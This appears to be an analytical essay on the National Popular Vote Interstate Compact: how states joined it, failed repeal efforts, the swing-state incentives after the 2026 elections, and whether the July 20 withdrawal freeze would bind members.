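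Hawaii joined the compact after its legislature overrode a veto by Governor Linda Lingle. She had vetoed the first bill in 2007, and the Senate overrode her, but House leaders did not try because they feared falling short of two-thirds, according to Reyes (2008), in *Popular-vote bill goes to Lingle*. A year later the House passed a new bill with only eight members voting against it. Lingle vetoed that one too, and on 1 May 2008 the House overrode her by 36 to 3 and the Senate by 20 to 4. The House had two votes more than the 34 it needed from its 51 members.

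In *Statement of Objections to Senate Bill No. 2898*, Lingle (2008) listed four elections (1968, 1980, 1988 and 2004) in which the compact would have given Hawaii's electors to a candidate its voters had rejected. She was right about all four, but the winner of the national popular vote became president each time, so Hawaii's electors would not have changed the result. She did not list 2000, when Hawaii voted for Al Gore and the compact would have made him president.

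### New York's bipartisan vote

New York's Senate passed the compact in 2010 and 2011, but the Assembly did not vote on it. The Assembly passed its own bill in 2013. On 25 March 2014 both chambers passed the same bill, by 102 to 33 in the Assembly and 57 to 4 in the Senate. FairVote's *Big New York Win for National Popular Vote Drive* reports that 30 Democrats and 27 Republicans in the Senate voted for it and two from each party voted against.

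Joseph Griffo, a Republican, sponsored the bill in the New York Senate. "I want to make New York State relevant in a national presidential campaign again," he said in a Senate release. The state's Republicans had a practical reason to support it, because their party's presidential candidates had won none of New York's electors since 1984. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the bill in April.

Griffo later sponsored another law to secure the state's place in the compact, and announced that Cuomo had signed it on 7 November 2016. The next day Trump won the presidency while losing the popular vote, and Republican support for the compact became rarer.

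### Colorado's referendum

Colorado's Senate passed the compact in 2019 by 19 to 16, with every Democrat in favour and every Republican against. The House passed it by 34 to 29, with six Democrats joining the Republicans in opposition. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 15 March. Two local officials, a Mesa County commissioner and the mayor of Monument, then began a petition to put the law to a referendum.

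Colorado's secretary of state certified the signatures in August 2019, and the petition suspended the state's approval of the compact until people voted on it in November 2020, according to Every Vote Equal's *Strategy for Enacting the National Popular Vote Compact*. Voters kept the law by 52.3 percent to 47.7, a margin of 146,216 votes. Every county that Donald Trump carried voted against the compact, and all but two of the counties Joe Biden carried voted for it.

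The Colorado vote is the only time a state's voters have decided directly whether to belong to the compact. Every Vote Equal cites years of polls showing high support for a national popular vote and concludes that supporters should use citizen initiatives, in which a petition puts a proposed law on the ballot. The Colorado result is a reason for caution, because the compact received a smaller share of the vote than Biden, who won about 55 percent there on the same day. Initiative campaigns in Maine, Arizona, Missouri and Michigan never submitted enough signatures to reach the ballot.

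A referendum petition could do more damage in Michigan, which the compact needs to reach 270 through the five newly Democratic states. Under Michigan's constitution, a valid petition suspends a law until voters approve it at the next general election. If Michigan joined in 2027, that election would be in November 2028, after the July 20 test. Opponents would need signatures equal to five percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. They might also face a lawsuit over whether voters can overrule a legislature on this subject, because the US Constitution gives power over electors to each state's "Legislature".

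### Narrow majorities in Minnesota, Maine and Virginia

In Minnesota the compact became law as part of a much larger bill. The House passed the bill with the compact in it, the Senate passed a version without it, and a conference committee put it back. The House passed the final version 69 to 62, the Senate passed it 34 to 31, and Governor Tim Walz signed it in May 2023. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation, which opposes the compact, alleges that Democratic leaders put the compact in the larger bill because they feared it would fail on its own. That may be true, since the Senate had passed another bill containing the compact that session by 34 to 33, and a single defection could have defeated that bill.

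Maine's legislature votes twice on every bill, once to pass it and again to enact it. In 2019 both chambers passed the compact, but the House refused to enact it. In 2024 both chambers enacted it, by 73 to 72 in the House and 18 to 12 in the Senate (NY1, 2024). Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, then let it become law without signing it. She saw merit in both sides and wanted the national debate to continue (Davis, 2025, *Effort to pull Maine out of national popular vote compact fails*). A governor can more easily take that view of a law that is not yet in force.

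Democrats controlled Virginia's government in 2020, but the compact passed only the House of Delegates, by 51 to 46, and died in a Senate committee. They regained full control in the 2025 elections. The following spring the House passed the bill by 61 to 36 and the Senate by 21 to 19, matching the party split in that chamber. All 42 of the House bill's sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it on 13 April 2026.

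### How the campaign worked

The organisation National Popular Vote promoted the same bill in one legislature after another. Legislators introduced it in 42 states in 2007 and in all 50 by 2019. National Popular Vote commissioned statewide polls, held seminars for legislators and hired lobbyists in almost every state that was seriously considering the bill. It also asked supporters to email their legislators and write to newspapers.

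The group campaigning for the compact has presented it as a cause for both parties, and employs a Democratic strategist, Alyssa Cass, and a self-described conservative Republican, Patrick Rosenstiel. Cass told NPR that most of the bills had passed "in a bipartisan way". New York's bill had support from both parties, but Colorado's had no Republican votes and Virginia's had no Republican sponsors.

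The campaign gained most of its members by trying again after a bill had failed. Only Maryland, New Jersey, Illinois and the District of Columbia joined in the first legislative session in which the compact reached a floor vote. In the other fifteen jurisdictions, an earlier bill had failed after at least one chamber voted on it. Oregon's House passed the compact in 2009, 2013, 2015 and 2017, and each time the bill died in a Senate committee. In 2019 the Senate passed it first, by 17 to 12, and the House agreed. Connecticut's House passed it by 76 to 69 in 2009, but the Senate did not vote on it. The state joined in 2018, after a House vote of 77 to 73.

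The campaign could persist because earlier enactments did not expire while it waited for new ones. Maryland's ten electoral votes from 2007 still counted when Virginia joined nineteen years later. The campaign needed a favourable majority only once in each state, as long as no later majority repealed the law.

### Attempts to repeal

No member jurisdiction has withdrawn from the compact so far. Repeal bills have failed in Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington, and opponents who sought a ballot initiative to withdraw Washington submitted no signatures. After the 2024 election, three Colorado Republicans sponsored a repeal bill, and all the Democrats on a House committee voted to kill it in February 2025. A Minnesota withdrawal bill went to the Senate's elections committee in January 2025 and got no further, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 720*.

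Maine came closest to withdrawing. In 2024, opponents of the compact failed to force a "people's veto", the state's name for a referendum on a new law. In 2025 the House voted 76 to 71 to withdraw, with three Democrats and two independents joining the Republicans. The Senate rejected the bill, and a motion to reverse that decision failed 17 to 18 on 17 June, according to the roll call for the Maine Senate's *An Act to Withdraw from the National Popular Vote Compact* (2025). If one senator had switched sides, the motion would have passed, but the bill would still have needed final enactment in both chambers, and Governor Mills could have vetoed it.

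The Daily Caller News Foundation's commentary cited the Maine vote and repeal hearings in Colorado and Rhode Island as a sign that members were reconsidering. Virginia joined the following spring, so the commentary was at least premature. But the failed repeals are weak evidence that members would stay in an active compact, because keeping an inactive law has as little effect on a state as passing one. Colorado's Democrats refused to leave after an election in which an active compact would have given the state's electors to Trump, but those electors had voted for Harris.

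### Did the condition make joining easy?

The condition let states join without waiting for one another. Maryland could enact the compact first, without the risk that the Amar brothers saw in a state pledging its electors alone. The condition may also have helped win Republican votes in New York and in the Oklahoma Senate, which passed the compact 28 to 18 in February 2014. However, the legislators mostly cited attention from candidates as their reason.

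Joining has not been easy, however. More than 25 times, one chamber of a state legislature passed the compact in a session when the other did not. National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes* lists six non-member states where at least one chamber has approved it: Arizona, Arkansas, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina and Oklahoma. Both chambers passed it in Nevada, but a Democratic governor vetoed it. Most of the other bills ended in committee, without a vote in the second chamber.

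The condition helps explain those failures. A legislature loses nothing in the next election by postponing the compact and gives up nothing by passing it, so leaders have little reason to spend time on it or press reluctant members of their own party. Legislators in one chamber can also pass the bill to take a popular position while expecting the other chamber to stop it.

The partisan record also suggests that delaying the law's effect did not persuade people who disliked what it would eventually do. Every state could join on the same terms, yet no legislature under full Republican control has enacted the compact and no Republican governor has signed it. The evidence about governors is limited because no bill has reached a Republican governor since 2008, which is itself a result of Republican legislatures not passing it.

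There is little evidence that legislatures became less willing to pass the compact as its members' total approached 270 electoral votes. Colorado's House passed it by 34 to 29 in 2009 and by the same margin in 2019, after the total had more than doubled. The majority for the compact in Virginia's House grew between 2020 and 2026, mainly because Democrats held more seats. But all nineteen jurisdictions joined knowing that their enactment would not put the compact into force, and the state that brings the total to 270 will have to vote without that assurance.

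## Why the compact stopped short of 270 and what the 2026 elections changed

The compact gained 130 electoral votes by the end of 2011 and only 92 in the next fifteen years. The slowdown has three common explanations: swing states would lose the attention that presidential campaigns give them, Republicans turned against a national popular vote, and legislators grow more cautious as their vote comes closer to changing how the country elects its president. Until November 2026, which of these was right made little practical difference, because Democrats did not control enough of the remaining states to reach 270. From January they will, and all five of the states they gained are swing states.

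### What swing states stand to lose

In 2014 Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, argued that the compact would need some Republican states to succeed. Every jurisdiction that had joined was reliably Democratic, and the other reliably Democratic states did not have enough electoral votes to bring the total to 270. He expected swing states to refuse because the compact would reduce their influence.

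Silver's arithmetic still holds. Kamala Harris carried 19 states and the District of Columbia in 2024, and all of them except New Hampshire have now joined. New Hampshire's four electoral votes would bring the total to 226, which is 44 short of 270. Colorado and Virginia were once swing states, but each had voted for the Democrat in at least three straight presidential elections before it joined.

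Swing states such as Pennsylvania would lose considerable influence under a national count. FairVote found that the 2004 presidential candidates put three-quarters of their resources in the last weeks of the campaign into five states, while 18 states received no visits or television advertising. Pennsylvania casts fewer than one in twenty of the country's votes, so under a national count a campaign would have no reason to give it much more than that share of its time and money.

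Nevada is the usual example of a swing state protecting its position. Its Democratic-controlled legislature passed the compact in 2019, but Governor Steve Sisolak, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Votebeat's *Democrats are within reach of neutering the Electoral College* (2026) attributes the veto to Nevada's outsized influence in presidential elections. Sisolak gave a slightly different reason, saying the compact would diminish the influence of states with small populations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats have gained control in more states* (2026). Like the governors of California and Hawaii before him, he also objected that his state might have to give its electors to a candidate its voters had rejected.

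Nevada's size gives it little influence. It has 1.1 percent of the electoral votes and cast just under 1 percent of the popular vote in 2024, so a national count would hardly change its weight. Wyoming is much smaller, and candidates ignore it. They visit Nevada because either party can win there. The compact would remove that advantage, whether or not it was the one Sisolak had in mind.

Sisolak's veto also came long before the compact could have taken effect, since Nevada's six votes would have raised the total only from 187 to 193. He was objecting to what the law would do if the compact reached 270, which might never happen.

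### Republican opinion before and after 2016

Silver thought the compact needed Republican states, and for a few years it seemed that some might join. Republican-led chambers passed it in New York in 2011, Oklahoma in 2014 and Arizona in 2016. Republican-led committees in Georgia and Missouri approved it unanimously. None of the five was a swing state at the time, so Republicans in safe states were responding to the same neglect that bothered Democrats in California. But the other chamber never passed the bill in Oklahoma or Arizona.

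Then Donald Trump won the presidency while losing the popular vote. In 2011, 54 percent of Republicans told Gallup they wanted to replace the Electoral College with a national popular vote. In November 2016, only 19 percent did, a fall Gallup attributed to the election result. No Republican-led chamber has passed the compact since.

Republicans had no good reason to expect their Electoral College advantage to last. Silver found almost no correlation, in presidential elections from 1864 to 2016, between the party the Electoral College helped in one election and the party it helped in the next. A legislator who opposed the compact in 2017 to protect a Republican advantage could not have known whether that advantage would still exist when the compact took effect.

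Republican voters' support for a national popular vote has since partly recovered. The Pew Research Center found 32 percent of them in favour in 2018 and 42 percent in 2022. Its most recent poll, in 2024, found 46 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of all Americans in favour, according to The Week's *Democrats’ electoral sweep opens a path to end the Electoral College*. Gallup found only 23 percent of Republicans in favour in 2020, so the two pollsters' figures should not be combined into one trend, but Pew's own figure has risen each time. Pew took its 2024 poll before Trump won the popular vote that November.

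Republican politicians have not moved with them. Tyler August, who leads the Republicans in the Wisconsin Assembly, said after the 2026 elections that the compact would disenfranchise the state's voters by letting results elsewhere override their choice. Voters can agree with him and still tell a pollster that they want a national popular vote, because pollsters ask about the system, not about their own state's electors. The compact's narrow win in Colorado's 2020 referendum suggests that some voters hold both views.

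Partisanship explains why Republican states stopped considering the compact after 2016, but not why only two states joined between 2012 and 2016, when Republican opinion was most favourable, or why Democratic legislatures in swing states later let the bill die.

### A model of the decision to join

A simple model, made up for illustration and using invented numbers, helps to separate the explanations. Suppose that a state joins the compact if

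S + p(B − L) > 0

Here S is what legislators gain by taking the position, minus the time and political effort of passing the bill, and p is the chance that their state's enactment decides whether the compact is in effect. B is what the legislators gain from a national popular vote, and L is the influence their state loses.

Let S be 1 and B be 5 for every state. A safe state has no influence to lose, so its L is 0, while a swing state's L is 12.

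| State | p | S + p(B − L) | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state, early on | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Safe state as tipping member | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Swing state, early on | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Swing state, with a 10 percent chance of making the difference | 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Swing state as tipping member | 1 | −6 | No |

Maryland was in the first row's position in 2007, when its legislators could vote for the compact because they liked the idea, without working out how a national election would affect the state. As the total approached 270, a safe state would support the compact even more. A swing state would turn against it once p rose above S/(L − B), which is one in seven with these numbers.

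If the condition worked this way for everyone, we would expect swing states to have joined early, when joining had no immediate effect, and the compact to have run into trouble only as it neared 270 electoral votes. Michigan and Nevada had the chance to join early and did not.

### Michigan and Nevada under Democratic legislatures

Democrats held Michigan's governorship and both legislative chambers in 2023 and 2024. Krause's *Michigan Democrats promise busy term after winning full state control* lists what they did in power, including clean energy mandates, gun control, free school meals, abortion protections and wider LGBTQ rights. The compact is not on the list, and neither chamber passed it. Michigan's 15 votes would have raised the compact's total from 205 to 220, still short of 270, so joining carried no risk of changing the 2024 election.

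Michigan's Democrats had small majorities, 56 to 54 in the House and 20 to 18 in the Senate, and the House was tied for several months after two Democrats left to become mayors. One reluctant member could have stopped the bill. Passage was still possible, since Minnesota's Democrats enacted the compact that year with a one-seat majority in their Senate, but Michigan's Democratic leaders chose to use their votes on other things.

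In Nevada, Democrats still controlled the legislature in 2023, but the new governor was a Republican. They passed the compact as a proposed amendment to the state constitution, which has to pass two successive legislatures and then win a popular vote. The 2025 legislature, also controlled by Democrats, did not pass it.

The Los Angeles Times reports that the Democrats could not find a way around the governor. That report is hard to reconcile with the procedure they used, because a Nevada governor cannot veto a constitutional amendment. They needed only to pass the same text again in 2025 and put it to the voters in November 2026. If the voters had approved it, Nevada would have raised the total to 228 electoral votes, still well below 270.

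In both states p was zero for the next presidential election, so under the model S cannot have been positive, meaning that legislators saw no gain in taking the position once they counted the effort. That is plausible in a swing state, where voters have no neglect to complain about and opponents can say that the bill gives away the state's influence.

Legislators may instead have looked further ahead. Had Michigan joined in 2023, its 15 electoral votes would still have counted toward 270 in 2028 or 2032, and might well have decided whether the compact took effect. If p is the chance that the enactment will ever matter, p was above zero even in 2023, so the loss of influence weighed against joining from the start. Sisolak's objections fit this explanation. The two cases don't show which explanation is right, but under either one the condition reassured swing states less than it reassured Maryland.

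Legislators' caution near the threshold cannot explain any of these failures, because no legislature has ever voted on the compact when its own electoral votes would have brought the total to 270.

### What the new Democratic governments have said

Besides Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, Democrats regained full control of Minnesota in November 2026. Minnesota is already a member of the compact, so Democratic control makes repeal there less likely. Patrick Rosenstiel, a consultant to National Popular Vote, said the group had sponsors for its bill ready in the new legislatures within a week of the elections.

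Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a likely candidate for president in 2028, has gone furthest. "I think that the national popular vote makes sense," he said on a podcast, adding that he would work with legislators on "the right mechanism". He did not promise to sign the compact, but NPR counts him among the governors open to doing so. His own interests are mixed, because a nominee who is popular at home has some reason to keep a system in which a modest lead in Pennsylvania is worth 19 electors.

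Nevada Governor-elect Aaron Ford said he would support joining the compact, according to The Center Square's *Midterms Could Prove Fatal to Electoral College*. Wisconsin's incoming governor, David Crowley, said that "we can do away with" the Electoral College and that he was interested in discussing the matter with the legislature, where Democrats will have their first majorities in 16 years.

Michigan's Democrats will have much larger majorities than they had in 2023, at 63 to 47 in the House and 23 to 15 in the Senate. Reiter (2026) notes in *Could Michigan Help Change How We Elect the President in 2028?* that Darrin Camilleri, the incoming Senate majority leader, has acknowledged that Michigan could decide whether the compact reaches 270. Votebeat reports that he is open to Michigan joining. Governor-elect Jocelyn Benson did not answer the Associated Press's questions about it. Legislators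 introduced a bill in July 2026, but it will lapse with the old legislature, so they will have to start again in January.

Arizona is the most doubtful of the five. Governor Katie Hobbs supported the compact in the past, but in a television interview after the elections she declined to say whether she still did. She said affordability, the border, water and public education were "top of mind", according to AP's *Democrats have gained control in more states*, an earlier version of the Los Angeles Times report. KNAU's *Hobbs claims mandate from Arizona voters after historic election* (2026) describes similar priorities among the new leaders of the legislature, where Democrats will control both chambers for the first time in six decades. The incoming Senate majority leader has nevertheless expressed openness to the compact, Votebeat reports.

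Hobbs's silence may be the first sign of the caution the model predicts. Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame who is sceptical of the compact, told the Associated Press that some supporters might have second thoughts now that a symbolic protest had become a real possibility. But Hobbs has just won re-election by talking about the cost of living, which gives her an ordinary reason to avoid the subject, and she has not said that the compact's prospects changed her mind.

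Trent England of Save Our States expects the opposite. He told The Center Square that Democratic leaders could use the compact to satisfy their party's left wing more cheaply than with new spending. The compact costs the state budget almost nothing, and many Democratic activists care about it. England opposes the compact and is guessing at Democrats' motives, but if he is right, S is higher than it was in 2023.

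### Who would have to cast the deciding vote

Unless a sixth state joins, the compact needs both Pennsylvania and Michigan but only two of Wisconsin, Arizona and Nevada. Suppose Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin have joined, bringing the total to 266 electoral votes. Nevada could refuse in order to remain a swing state, but if Arizona then joined, Nevada would lose its influence anyway and would have had no part in the decision. The more likely Arizona is to join, the lower Nevada's p, and the less Nevada gains by refusing. This reasoning doesn't apply to Pennsylvania or Michigan, because the compact needs both.

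A state that votes early still faces this choice. If Pennsylvania acts first and its legislators see a 30 percent chance that enough other states will follow, the invented numbers put the value of joining at 1 + 0.3(5 − 12), or −1.1. They would join only if they thought that chance was below one in seven. Maryland's legislators could treat their vote as a statement of principle, but Pennsylvania's can do so only if they expect too few other states to follow.

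These numbers are for the case where L is larger than B, which may not be true for Democrats in 2027. Many of them remember 2000 and 2016, when their candidate won the most votes and lost. Four of the five states voted for Trump in 2016, and an active compact would have obliged them to appoint electors for Hillary Clinton, making her president. Democratic legislators in Lansing or Harrisburg might accept less attention from candidates in return for protection against another such loss. The compact now depends on whether enough of them do, since the condition can no longer postpone the choice for long.

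### The route to July 20, 2028

A governor's signature before July 20, 2028 will not always meet the July 20 test, because new laws can take effect only after a waiting period in some cases, and some states let opponents suspend a law by petition. The table gives the usual rules in the five states.

| State | When a new law normally takes effect | Can a petition suspend it until November 2028? |
|---|---|---|
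| Arizona | After 90 days from the end of the session | Yes |
| Michigan | After 90 days from the end of the session | Yes, unless the law includes a qualifying appropriation |
| Nevada | On 1 October after passage | No |
| Pennsylvania | After 60 days from enactment | No |
| Wisconsin | On the day after publication | No |

The waiting period matters most in Michigan. Its legislature usually ends its yearly session in late December, so a law it passed in 2027 would take effect around the end of March 2028, in good time. A law it passed in 2028 would normally take effect in the spring of 2029. The legislature can give a law immediate effect by a two-thirds vote of each chamber, but the Democrats will be 11 votes short in the House and three short in the Senate.

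They could instead end the 2028 session early, by about 20 April. Michigan's Democrats adjourned early in 2023, in mid-November, so that a law moving the presidential primary would take effect in time. Doing so in an election year would mean giving up most of the remaining session, so 2027 is the realistic year for Michigan.

Arizona has a similar waiting period and a similar way around it. An emergency law takes effect at once and is not subject to a referendum petition, but it needs two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats will have exactly two-thirds of the Senate, with 20 of 30 seats, but only 37 of 60 seats in the House, three short of two-thirds. Without Republican help, Arizona too should pass the compact in 2027, or else finish its 2028 session by about 20 April.

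Opponents in Arizona could then try to suspend the law. They would have 90 days after the session to collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. If they succeeded, the law could not take effect unless voters approved it in the November 2028 general election. Arizona's 11 electoral votes would therefore not count toward the compact's total on July 20.

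The same threat exists in Michigan, but the legislature has a way to block it. The state's constitution bars referendum petitions against laws that appropriate money to state institutions, and in 2001 the Michigan Supreme Court held that including such an appropriation protects the whole law, even if the law is mainly about something else. Democrats included one in their 2023 repeal of the state's right-to-work law, which had barred compulsory union fees. They could do the same with the compact, for instance by giving election officials money to carry it out. Opponents would call this a trick to keep the question from voters, and might sue.

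Opponents in Nevada can petition for a referendum, but the law stays in force until the vote. Timing is a problem, though, because the legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, for at most 120 days, and so will finish around the beginning of June 2027. If it does not pass the compact by then, Ford would have to call a special session before July 2028. Nevada's legislators may therefore have to vote before they know what Michigan or Pennsylvania will do.

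Pennsylvania and Wisconsin have no procedure for a statewide petition against a new law. The coalition least exposed to petitions is therefore Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin and Nevada, provided Michigan's law includes an appropriation. It is also the smallest that reaches 270, with 272 votes, so Arizona's enactment would be useful even though opponents might suspend it.

The campaign is looking beyond these five states, which would bring the total to 283. Rosenstiel told The Center Square that its organisers were interested in states that could bring it above 286. Before the elections, *National Popular Vote Interstate Compact members and potential members*, Wolf's spreadsheet for the elections newsletter The Downballot, listed Alaska as a state that might join by 2028, even though it had voted for Trump. Alaska has only three electoral votes, but they could be needed to reach 270 if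 a petition suspended Michigan's law. The other four states would then bring the total to 268, and Alaska would raise it to 271.

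## Leaving the compact and whether the promise binds

A state can leave the compact at any time by repealing its compact law, but the withdrawal freeze delays any departure in the last six months of a presidential term. For the 2028 election, the freeze would run from July 20, 2028 to the inauguration on January 20, 2029, or longer if no president or vice president had qualified by then. According to Every Vote Equal, the freeze is meant to keep states from leaving for partisan reasons in the middle of a campaign.

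Some compacts bind their members for longer. National Popular Vote's *Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact* cites an agreement on placing children across state lines, which binds a state for two years after its repeal takes effect. The popular vote compact has no such notice period, so a state could leave on July 19 of an election year.

### Leaving before the compact takes effect

The freeze is one of the compact's terms, so it binds no state until the compact takes effect. Until then, a member could repeal its law even in October of an election year and appoint its electors as it always has. If Maine left tomorrow, the compact's total would fall from 222 electoral votes to 218, with no other immediate effect.

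Maine would lose nothing by leaving, but its departure could delay the compact for the other members. If Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin and Nevada joined, the total without Maine's four votes would be 268, short of the 270 needed. With Arizona instead of Wisconsin, it would be 269.

### A repeal in June and a repeal in August

Suppose those four states join the compact, it takes effect with 272 electoral votes, and Wisconsin, which has ten, then decides to leave. If Wisconsin's repeal takes effect in June 2028, the members will have 262 votes on July 20, eight too few. The compact will be dormant through the election, and the candidates will go back to focusing on swing states.

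If Wisconsin repeals the law in August instead, the members will already have passed the July 20 test with 272 votes. The freeze will delay Wisconsin's departure until the inauguration in January 2029, so it will still have to appoint the national winner's electors, even if its own voters preferred someone else. The other members will then need eight more votes before July 20, 2032.

Until July 19, any member of a 272-vote coalition could lawfully cancel the national popular election for all of them by withdrawing. A legislature could repeal the law after seeing early summer polls if its party looked likely to lose the popular vote but win the Electoral College. The freeze on withdrawals protects candidates from a rule change late in the campaign, but it doesn't prevent a repeal before the freeze begins.

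A June repeal would not always come in time, because new laws in many states take effect only after a delay. In Massachusetts the delay is ordinarily 90 days after enactment, according to National Popular Vote, so a repeal that the governor signed on June 10 would take effect on September 8. The compact does not specify whether a withdrawal "occurs" when the repeal is signed or when it takes effect. If it occurs in September, the freeze applies and Massachusetts stays. If it occurs in June, Massachusetts could leave in September, after the members had passed the July 20 test, and the remaining members would have to support the national winner with only 261 electoral votes between them.

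Every Vote Equal discusses only a repeal that is both enacted and takes effect during the freeze. If a state enacted a repeal before the freeze and it took effect during the freeze, a court would probably treat the later date as the date of withdrawal, because the compact counts a state as joining only once its law has taken effect. The court would also have good reason to avoid an election in which the members had to keep their promise without enough electoral votes to elect a president.

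### What federal law prevents

In 2008 John Samples of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggested that a state could wait for the results of an election and then withdraw. The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 now requires states to appoint electors "in accordance with the laws of the State enacted prior to election day". A repeal passed after the election on 7 November 2028 would therefore come too late, whether or not the compact's freeze on withdrawals was valid.

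In 2000, Democrats controlled lawmaking in four states that George W. Bush carried. Any one of the four could have made Al Gore president by changing how it appointed its electors after the election. None did, and National Popular Vote argues that this was because everyone knew it would have been illegal. But the legislators may also have feared their own voters, who had just chosen Bush.

Florida's Republican legislators showed less restraint in December 2000, when they called a special session under a federal provision that let a legislature appoint electors if the state had "failed to make a choice" on Election Day. The state House passed a resolution reaffirming Bush's electors, but the Senate had not acted when the US Supreme Court ended the dispute. Congress repealed that provision in 2022, so a legislature can no longer use it to escape the compact.

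The 2022 act does not stop a state from repealing the compact in August, because a law passed then is still "enacted prior to election day". The act requires Wisconsin to follow whichever law is in force in November, which is the compact if the freeze is valid and the repeal if it is not. For the 110 days between July 20 and Election Day, the promise therefore depends on the compact alone.

### The compact as a contract

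The Constitution's Contracts Clause forbids a state to pass any law "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". National Popular Vote argues that an August repeal would violate the clause, since each member promised the others not to leave during those months. A legislature usually cannot bind its successors, but courts have often held states to the terms of their compacts.

The closest parallel is *West Virginia ex rel. Dyer v. Sims*. West Virginia had joined a compact to clean up the Ohio River, and in 1949 its legislature set aside $12,250 for the state's share of the costs. The state auditor refused to pay. He argued, among other things, that the compact unlawfully committed future legislatures to spend money. West Virginia's highest court ruled the state's membership invalid. The US Supreme Court reversed, holding that one state could not nullify such an agreement on its own.

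Congress had consented to the Ohio River compact, though, and Justice Robert Jackson relied partly on that consent in a separate opinion. Congressional consent turns a compact into federal law, which overrides conflicting state law. National Popular Vote obscures this in a footnote that quotes the Supreme Court as writing that a compact "is not just a contract" but also preempts contrary state law. The footnote leaves out the words in between, "a federal statute enacted by Congress". Congress has not consented to the popular vote compact, so the member states would have to rely on the Contracts Clause.

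Congress never consented to the Interstate Compact on the Placement of Children, but in *McComb v. Wambaugh* (1991) a federal appeals court wrote that no member state could change its terms alone. The group National Popular Vote relies on that statement, although the court did not enforce the compact against any state because it found that the compact did not apply to the child in the case. California courts later considered how far a compact of this kind binds a legislature.

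In 1974 California joined the Multistate Tax Compact, which let companies divide their income among states using either a common formula or the one in a state's own law. In 1993 the legislature imposed a different formula without leaving the compact, and six companies later sued for refunds of about $34 million. A state appeals court sided with them in 2012, in an opinion that National Popular Vote quotes at length as proof that compacts are binding. But the California Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 31 December 2015 (Alston & Bird, *Gillette Overturned*, 2016).

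The court in *The Gillette Company v. Franchise Tax Board* (Corrigan, 2015) found that the Multistate Tax Compact was not a binding contract. Its members had no obligations to one another and could leave at any time without notice, and California's membership had not depended on any other state's action. The court left open whether a compact without congressional consent can override other state laws. Courts in Oregon, Texas and Minnesota had also found the tax compact not binding, according to *California Supreme Court Holds Multistate Tax Compact is Not Binding*, by the tax consultancy Ryan. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled for a taxpayer, IBM, but the legislature retroactively overturned the result.

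The US Supreme Court declined to hear the California case in October 2016. This was not a ruling on who was right, though CPA Practice Advisor (2016) described it as implicitly upholding the decision.

The popular vote compact looks much more like a contract than the tax compact did. Each member promises its electors in return for the other members' promises, and none has to perform until enough have joined. The freeze also limits when a member can leave. The main feature in the California court's test that the compact lacks is a joint commission, but a court applying that test would probably still find a contract. The two California courts disagreed, however, when they applied the test to the tax compact.

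A state that wanted to leave in August would have another defence. Jipping (2020), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued in *The National Popular Vote* that the compact cannot operate without congressional consent, however many states join. If he is right, there is no valid contract for an August repeal to break. Hans von Spakovsky, a former member of the Federal Election Commission, has also pointed out that states could leave the tax compact at any time, which was one reason the Supreme Court allowed it to operate without consent. The freeze therefore helps the members show that they made a contract, but makes it harder to show that they could do so without Congress's consent.

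### New York v. New Jersey

The leading recent case on leaving a compact is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. New Jersey* (2023). In 1953 the two states created a commission to fight organised crime at their shared port. Most of the work later moved to the New Jersey side, and in 2018 New Jersey passed a law to withdraw. The compact had no clause about withdrawal, and New York objected.

The Court unanimously allowed New Jersey to leave. It applied the ordinary rule that either party may end a contract for indefinite, continuing performance if the contract has no terms on ending it. It also reasoned that a state does not easily give up its sovereignty, and that neither state had expected the commission to last forever. The rule does not cover compacts that set boundaries, divide water or transfer property, because these do more than call for continuing performance.

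The popular vote compact also calls for continuing performance, but it has a withdrawal clause, so the Court would start from that clause instead of the ordinary rule. The opinion noted that other compacts limit withdrawal, including one for the Delaware River basin that a state can end only after 100 years. The six-month freeze is modest by comparison, but the opinion gives it only limited support, because Congress had approved both the port compact and the Delaware agreement. The Court did not consider how firmly such a clause binds when Congress has not approved it, or when it limits a power that the Constitution gives to the legislature.

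### Can a legislature give up its power over electors?

In *McPherson v. Blacker* (1892), which affirmed the legislatures' broad power over electors, the Supreme Court quoted a Senate report stating that this power "can neither be taken away nor abdicated". *The National Popular Vote Compact Just Signed by Abigail Spanberger*, a piece in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, uses the quotation to argue against the freeze. It argues that a legislature that joins the compact abdicates power belonging to its successors, who may want to appoint electors differently in August. Law professor Norman Williams makes a more cautious version of the argument, saying it is unclear whether the compact could bind a state that chose to withdraw after July 20.

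National Popular Vote replies that the legislature's power over electors is subject to the rest of the Constitution. In *Williams v. Rhodes* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected Ohio's claim to absolute power over how it chose electors and held that the state had to respect equal protection. The Contracts Clause also limits the states, and National Popular Vote sees no reason to exempt their power over electors from it.

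This refutes the claim that nothing can limit a legislature's choice, but it leaves open whether a legislature can make an enforceable contract about electors. The Supreme Court has long held that a state cannot bargain away certain basic powers, such as its power to protect public health, and that a contract to do so creates no obligation. A state leaving in August would argue that its power over electors is one of those powers.

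The freeze is easier to defend than a permanent surrender would be. It lasts six months, and a new legislature can avoid it by repealing the law before July 20. Also, *McPherson* did not involve a promise between states. These are good reasons to expect a court to uphold the freeze, but no court has ruled on a compact about presidential electors, and the judges would have to decide in the middle of a campaign.

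### Who would enforce the promise

The promise matters most in a state whose voters chose the candidate who lost the national popular vote. Suppose the compact governs the 2028 election with 272 votes and every state votes as it did in 2016. The Democrat wins the popular vote but loses Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. The members give her all 272 of their votes, and New Hampshire, which is not a member, adds four, for a total of 276. If Wisconsin broke its promise and appointed Republican electors, she would have 266 and the Republican would win with 272.

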